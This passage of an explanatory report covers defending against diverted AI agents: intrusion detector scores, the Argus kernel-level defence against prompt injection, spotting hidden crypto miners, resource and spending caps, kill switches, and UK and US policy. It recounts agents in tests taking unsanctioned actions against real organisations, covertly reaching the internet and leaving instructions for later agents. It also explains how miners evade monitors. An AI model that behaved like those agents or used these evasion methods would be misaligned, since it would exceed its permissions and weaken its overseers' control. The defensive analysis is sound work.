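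The researchers scored the detectors by AUROC, the probability that a detector ranks a random malicious session above a random harmless one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1. When a tool secretly copied credentials into a log, detectors that read the transcript averaged 0.586 and those that read system calls averaged 0.976, because the theft never appeared in the transcript. The transcript detectors did better on planted references in retrieved documents (0.906 against 0.703), since that attack mainly changed text.

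On attacks that exhausted resources, the detectors scored 0.915 using the transcript, 0.939 using system calls and 0.973 using both. These scores may not carry over to the helper's computation, because the detectors' numerical data counted system calls, files and addresses but did not include processor or GPU use.

All these scores come from detectors that had seen the same kinds of attack in training. On unfamiliar kinds, the best detector scored 0.922 using system calls alone. Falco scored 0.572 with its default rules, which suit servers better than agents. *guardscope* (2026) describes Falco and a similar tool, Tetragon, as recording process activity across a whole machine, so Falco's poor score is due more to its rules than to a lack of data.

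AUROC doesn't show how many false alarms an operator would get at a particular setting. King and colleagues also ran their detectors only on sessions that had ended, so the experiment doesn't show how quickly the detectors could have raised an alarm.

### Blocking an action before it takes effect

*Kernel-Layer Runtime Defense for LLM Agents Against Indirect Prompt Injection* (Kashyap, Shivakumar and colleagues, 2026) describes Argus, a system that uses eBPF to intervene while the agent works. Argus reads the user's request from the agent's traffic and works out which files and addresses the task needs. It lets routine operations go ahead. If a process attempts an operation outside the task that could leak data or damage the machine, Argus pauses the process before the operation takes effect. It then checks whether the operation fits the request, using fixed rules and, if necessary, a small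 language model.

If it doesn't, Argus kills that process and its descendants but leaves the agent running. The agent sees that its command failed and can try another approach. After ten interventions, Argus ends the whole session.

The researchers tested Argus on 126 attack scenarios and 43 harmless ones, running each five times. They counted an attack as successful if it worked at least once.

| Agent's model | Attack success without Argus | Attack success with Argus | Harmless scenarios with a false alarm |
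|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 97.3% | 38.9% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 55.9% | 27.9% | 4.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 8.1% | 0% | 0% |
| GLM-5.2 | 56.8% | 36.9% | 27.9% |

The paper's headline figure, an average defence rate of 74.1%, includes attacks that the models refused on their own. The average fall in attack success, 28.6 percentage points, is a better measure of what Argus added. With Argus on, at least 73.3% of attempts to run commands or steal credentials failed with every model. For attacks through files, web pages and search results, the figure was only 20% to 46.7% with every model except Opus, because these attacks use the same system calls as ordinary work.

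Argus took 21 milliseconds on average to attach to an agent, not counting the time paused processes spend waiting for a decision.

Argus would probably let the helper's computation run, since a plain calculation sends no data out and changes nothing outside the project. A miner would be easier to stop, because Argus could pause it when it tried to contact its mining pool.

### Recognising a miner

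Steady load is the most obvious sign of cryptocurrency mining. Mining earns more the longer it runs, so a miner may keep the processor or GPU busy for days, while software tests and installations usually run in bursts. But training a model also keeps a GPU busy for days, so steady load is normal on a training server, and the operator may be more worried by a drop.

An attacker can also limit a miner to a fifth of the processor, which could look like normal variation in usage. Each machine would then earn roughly a fifth as much, but the attacker could compensate by infecting five times as many. The campaign that Darktrace studied already earned only about 2 cents per machine per day.

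Network traffic can be a more specific sign of mining, because most mining pools use a recognisable message format called Stratum. A monitor can look for that format or for known pool addresses. Network alerts exposed ROME's mining at Alibaba. But an attacker can encrypt the messages and relay them through an ordinary server. The monitor then detects only a long-lived connection to an unfamiliar address, and a training job that reports its progress to an outside service may have one too. A throttled miner sends its pool fewer results, so its traffic is harder to spot.

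Security software can also recognise known mining programs, such as XMRig, by their hashes or by distinctive pieces of code. Throttling a known program doesn't hide it from these checks, but recompiling it changes its hash. Looser rules, such as looking for code that keeps a GPU busy, also match legitimate training tools, as the false alarms in MalTool suggest. A disk scan can miss a miner that runs only in memory, like the one on Wiz's LiteLLM decoys, but a monitor that recorded every process start would still log it.

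An unfamiliar program that runs at a steady load and repeatedly tries to reach a blocked address deserves attention, even if none of these signs would be alarming alone. But a customer who uses a hosted agent to train a personal model may produce only the steady load, and a search for cryptocurrency miners would miss this.

### Limits on computing and spending

An operator can enforce resource limits without knowing what a program is doing. On Linux, the operator can apply several of them to a control group, so that they cover the helper and every process it starts. If a limit applied to each process separately, the helper could get around it by starting more processes.

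| Limit | What it prevents | What can still happen |
|---|---|---|
| Processor share | One task slowing down all the others | A slow computation that never ends |
| Memory | One task using up the machine's memory | A long computation that needs little memory |
| Run time | A computation that continues for days | Many short runs, one after another |
| Number of processes | A program copying itself until nothing else can start | A miner, which needs only one process |
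| Spending | A very large bill | Wasted computing on machines the operator already owns |

Memory limits can slow cryptocurrency mining. Monero's mining algorithm needs more than two gigabytes of memory in its fast mode and about 256 megabytes in a much slower one. A microVM with half a gigabyte, like the one in Andronchik and Lokhmakov's tests, would have room only for the slow mode.

A run-time limit should apply to every process in the control group. If the harness stops only the main script, a background service can keep running, as in Trend Micro's demonstration with ChatGPT's interpreter. The operator also has to choose between limiting elapsed time and limiting processor time. A process that mostly waits can stay alive for hours under a processor-time limit, while an elapsed-time limit may interrupt a legitimate job that is waiting for a download.

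These limits don't usually restrict GPU time. The operator can instead deny GPU access to tasks that don't need it, or give a task a fixed share of the GPU if the hardware allows it.

An account also needs a total limit. If a hosted agent allows each run two processor cores for ten minutes, a customer can use at most 20 core-minutes per run, but 100 runs a day would add up to more than 33 core-hours. One of the agents in the AgentDoS experiment had a similar weakness.

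### Calculating the maximum loss

Spending caps and fast detection both limit the cost of a diverted agent. If the cost rate is constant, the maximum loss is

*L* = min(*C*, *r* × (*t*₁ + *t*₂)),

where *C* is the spending cap, *r* is the cost per hour, *t*₁ is the time to detect the problem and *t*₂ is the time to stop it.

Suppose an attacker uses an agent's cloud key to rent 20 GPU servers at $30 an hour each, so *r* is $600 an hour. The operator notices after five hours and takes another hour to stop the servers. Without a cap, the loss is $600 × 6 = $3,600. A cap of $1,000 would stop the spending after one hour and 40 minutes. If the operator could detect the attack and stop the servers in 40 minutes, the loss would be $400 and the cap would make no difference.

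The cap has to block spending as soon as it is reached. Some budget tools only send a warning, and billing figures can arrive hours late. With an eight-hour delay, the attacker could spend another $4,800 after reaching the $1,000 cap, but the operator in the example would notice before then, so the loss would again be $3,600. Limiting how many servers the key can rent would help in either case by lowering *r*.

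Detecting unauthorised activity can take much longer than stopping it. The *Incident Report* from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests the abilities of advanced AI models, describes a cybersecurity test in which agents took unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations between 25 and 28 July 2026. The actions included an attempt to insert malicious code into an open-source project. Staff ended every run within an hour of the first alert, which came from general network monitoring rather than a system designed to watch the test.

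At $600 an hour, three days of undetected activity would cost $43,200. Detecting it a day earlier would save $14,400, while shutting it down instantly rather than within an hour would save at most $600. These figures cover only computing costs. An agent can steal a password in seconds, and no spending cap would limit the damage from that.

### What a kill switch has to reach

A kill switch is a control that stops an agent and everything it has started, and withdraws its access. Closing the agent's window may do very little of this.

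| What to stop | Why it may outlast the agent | What the operator has to do |
|---|---|---|
| The agent | Its harness or another program may restart it | Stop the harness and block new sessions |
| Child processes | They can continue after their parent ends | End the whole control group |
| Background services | The operating system may restart them | Disable them before stopping them |
| Scheduled jobs | The scheduler starts them later | Remove them from every scheduler the agent could change |
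| Remote machines | They run independently of the agent's machine | Shut them down from a separate administrator account |
| Credentials | A copy can work from anywhere | Revoke them and end any sessions opened with them |

The operator should revoke credentials early in the shutdown, because an attacker with a working key can rent new machines as fast as the operator deletes the old ones. The operator also needs a list of what the agent has started, which the monitor's records can supply. Simple deletion commands may fail, as they did in the mining campaign AWS described, because the attacker had turned on deletion protection.

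Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) points out that a large AI system runs on many computers, so unplugging one machine won't stop it. It describes Agent Kill Switch, a product from Salesforce's MuleSoft that can halt a single request, session or agent, or a company's entire account. The product also blocks the agent's credentials. MuleSoft says its stop order holds even if the agent tries to evade it, but blocking credentials alone would not end a running computation that doesn't need them.

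### Stopping a process or destroying its environment

Killing one process, as Argus does, preserves the rest of the agent's work and is a reasonable response to a single suspicious command. But the operator has to know which processes are involved, and a hostile program may already have changed a file or scheduled another job.

Destroying the container or virtual machine removes every process, service and scheduled job inside it, including those the operator didn't know about. It also destroys unsaved work and evidence. The operator can reduce the loss of evidence by first cutting off the network and saving a copy of the machine's disk and memory. The copy may contain the payload, so nobody should restart it with network access.

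Neither method affects anything outside the environment. In AISI's incident, one agent left public messages on GitHub with instructions for reusing its accounts and files, and later agents found and used them. AISI had to work with GitHub to remove what the agent had left behind.

Rebuilding an environment also doesn't fix the weakness that an agent exploited. ACS, Australia's professional body for computing, reports that agents in an OpenAI test turned a package-management system into a message board and used it to reach the internet. They posted so much that the system became unstable. Researchers rebuilt it, and agents in a later test did the same thing.

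### Automatic stops and false alarms

The later OpenAI test led to a break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* attributes the incident mainly to an internal research prototype that the company had not intended to release. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), a monitoring tool had raised an alert on 27 June. Staff traced it to the message board but decided that the test didn't need to stop.

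OpenAI has since changed what happens when staff don't reach a decision. Axios reports that responders must pause the activity unless they identify the alert as a false alarm within 30 minutes. CyberScoop reports instead that staff receive an alert within 30 minutes and that unresolved problems pause the work automatically. Both versions pause the work when staff are unsure, but neither would have helped in June if staff had still judged the alert harmless.

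Whether to stop an agent automatically depends on the cost of a mistake. In the example with 20 rented servers, waiting half an hour for a person to decide costs $300 if the alarm is real. Suppose a false alarm would waste $20 of work, and let *p* be the probability that the alarm is real. An automatic stop is worthwhile if

300*p* > 20(1 − *p*),

which means that *p* must be above 6.25%. It can therefore make sense to stop automatically even if about 14 of every 15 alarms are false, as can easily happen when attacks are rare. If a false alarm would ruin a training run worth $5,000, *p* would have to be above 94%.

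A milder response makes false alarms less disruptive. Argus raised a false alarm in 27.9% of the harmless scenarios with GLM-5.2, but the agent's task completion rate fell only from 98.4% to 97.6%, because Argus usually stopped just one command. Kashyap and colleagues add that if every alarm ended the session, an attacker could use planted instructions to force restarts at will. Pausing a process also lets the operator resume it after a false alarm, though a rented machine keeps costing money in the meantime.

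An automatic stop can't help if the monitor misses the attack. Axios reports that Anthropic's monitoring system faced 40 simulated attacks, ten times each, and missed 20 of them in all ten trials. It caught only eight every time. Limits on time and spending still apply to missed attacks because they don't depend on an alarm.

### Official advice in Britain and a bill in the United States

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published interim advice on AI agents on 20 August 2026. *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the NCSC tells organisations to make sure they can halt an agent's activity immediately, if necessary by cutting off its network access and its connection to the model. ACS quotes the advice as saying operators should "always be able to 'pull the plug'" when they learn of an incident.

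The advice also recommends real-time monitoring, a separate identity for each agent and short-lived credentials. It includes keys and logged-in sessions in an agent's "blast radius", meaning what a failure can damage. This matters for a kill switch because cutting off the model stops the agent from choosing new actions but doesn't stop a miner it has already started. In earlier guidance, described in Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Use*, the NCSC told organisations to decide before deployment who can stop an agent. The NCSC said in August that formal guidance would eventually replace the interim advice.

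Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (H.R. 9917) in the U.S. House of Representatives on 23 July 2026. The text on Lieu's website would require certain companies to be able to stop running an AI system, cut off access for particular users or for everyone, and shut the system down. The Department of Homeland Security would have 90 days after enactment to write the rules.

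After a serious incident, the department could order any of these measures. The company would have to preserve the model and its records, and an appeal to the department would not suspend the order. Defying an order could cost up to $20 million a day, and other violations up to $2 million a day.

The bill covers only systems that took more than $100 million of computing to develop, and only companies that offer them to others and earned at least $500 million from them in the previous year. It defines a serious incident as one involving at least ten deaths, $100 million in damage, interference with a shutdown, concealment from a monitor, or loss of control. The definition excludes structured testing, so it might not have covered the Hugging Face break-in, which began during a test. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) adds that the model involved was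 unreleased, while the bill covers systems that companies offer to others.

In late November, the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu wanted Congress to pass it before the session ended in January, when unfinished bills lapse. The bill would mainly require model providers to control access to their own systems. It would not require a company that uses a coding agent to find and stop the processes the agent started on the company's machines.
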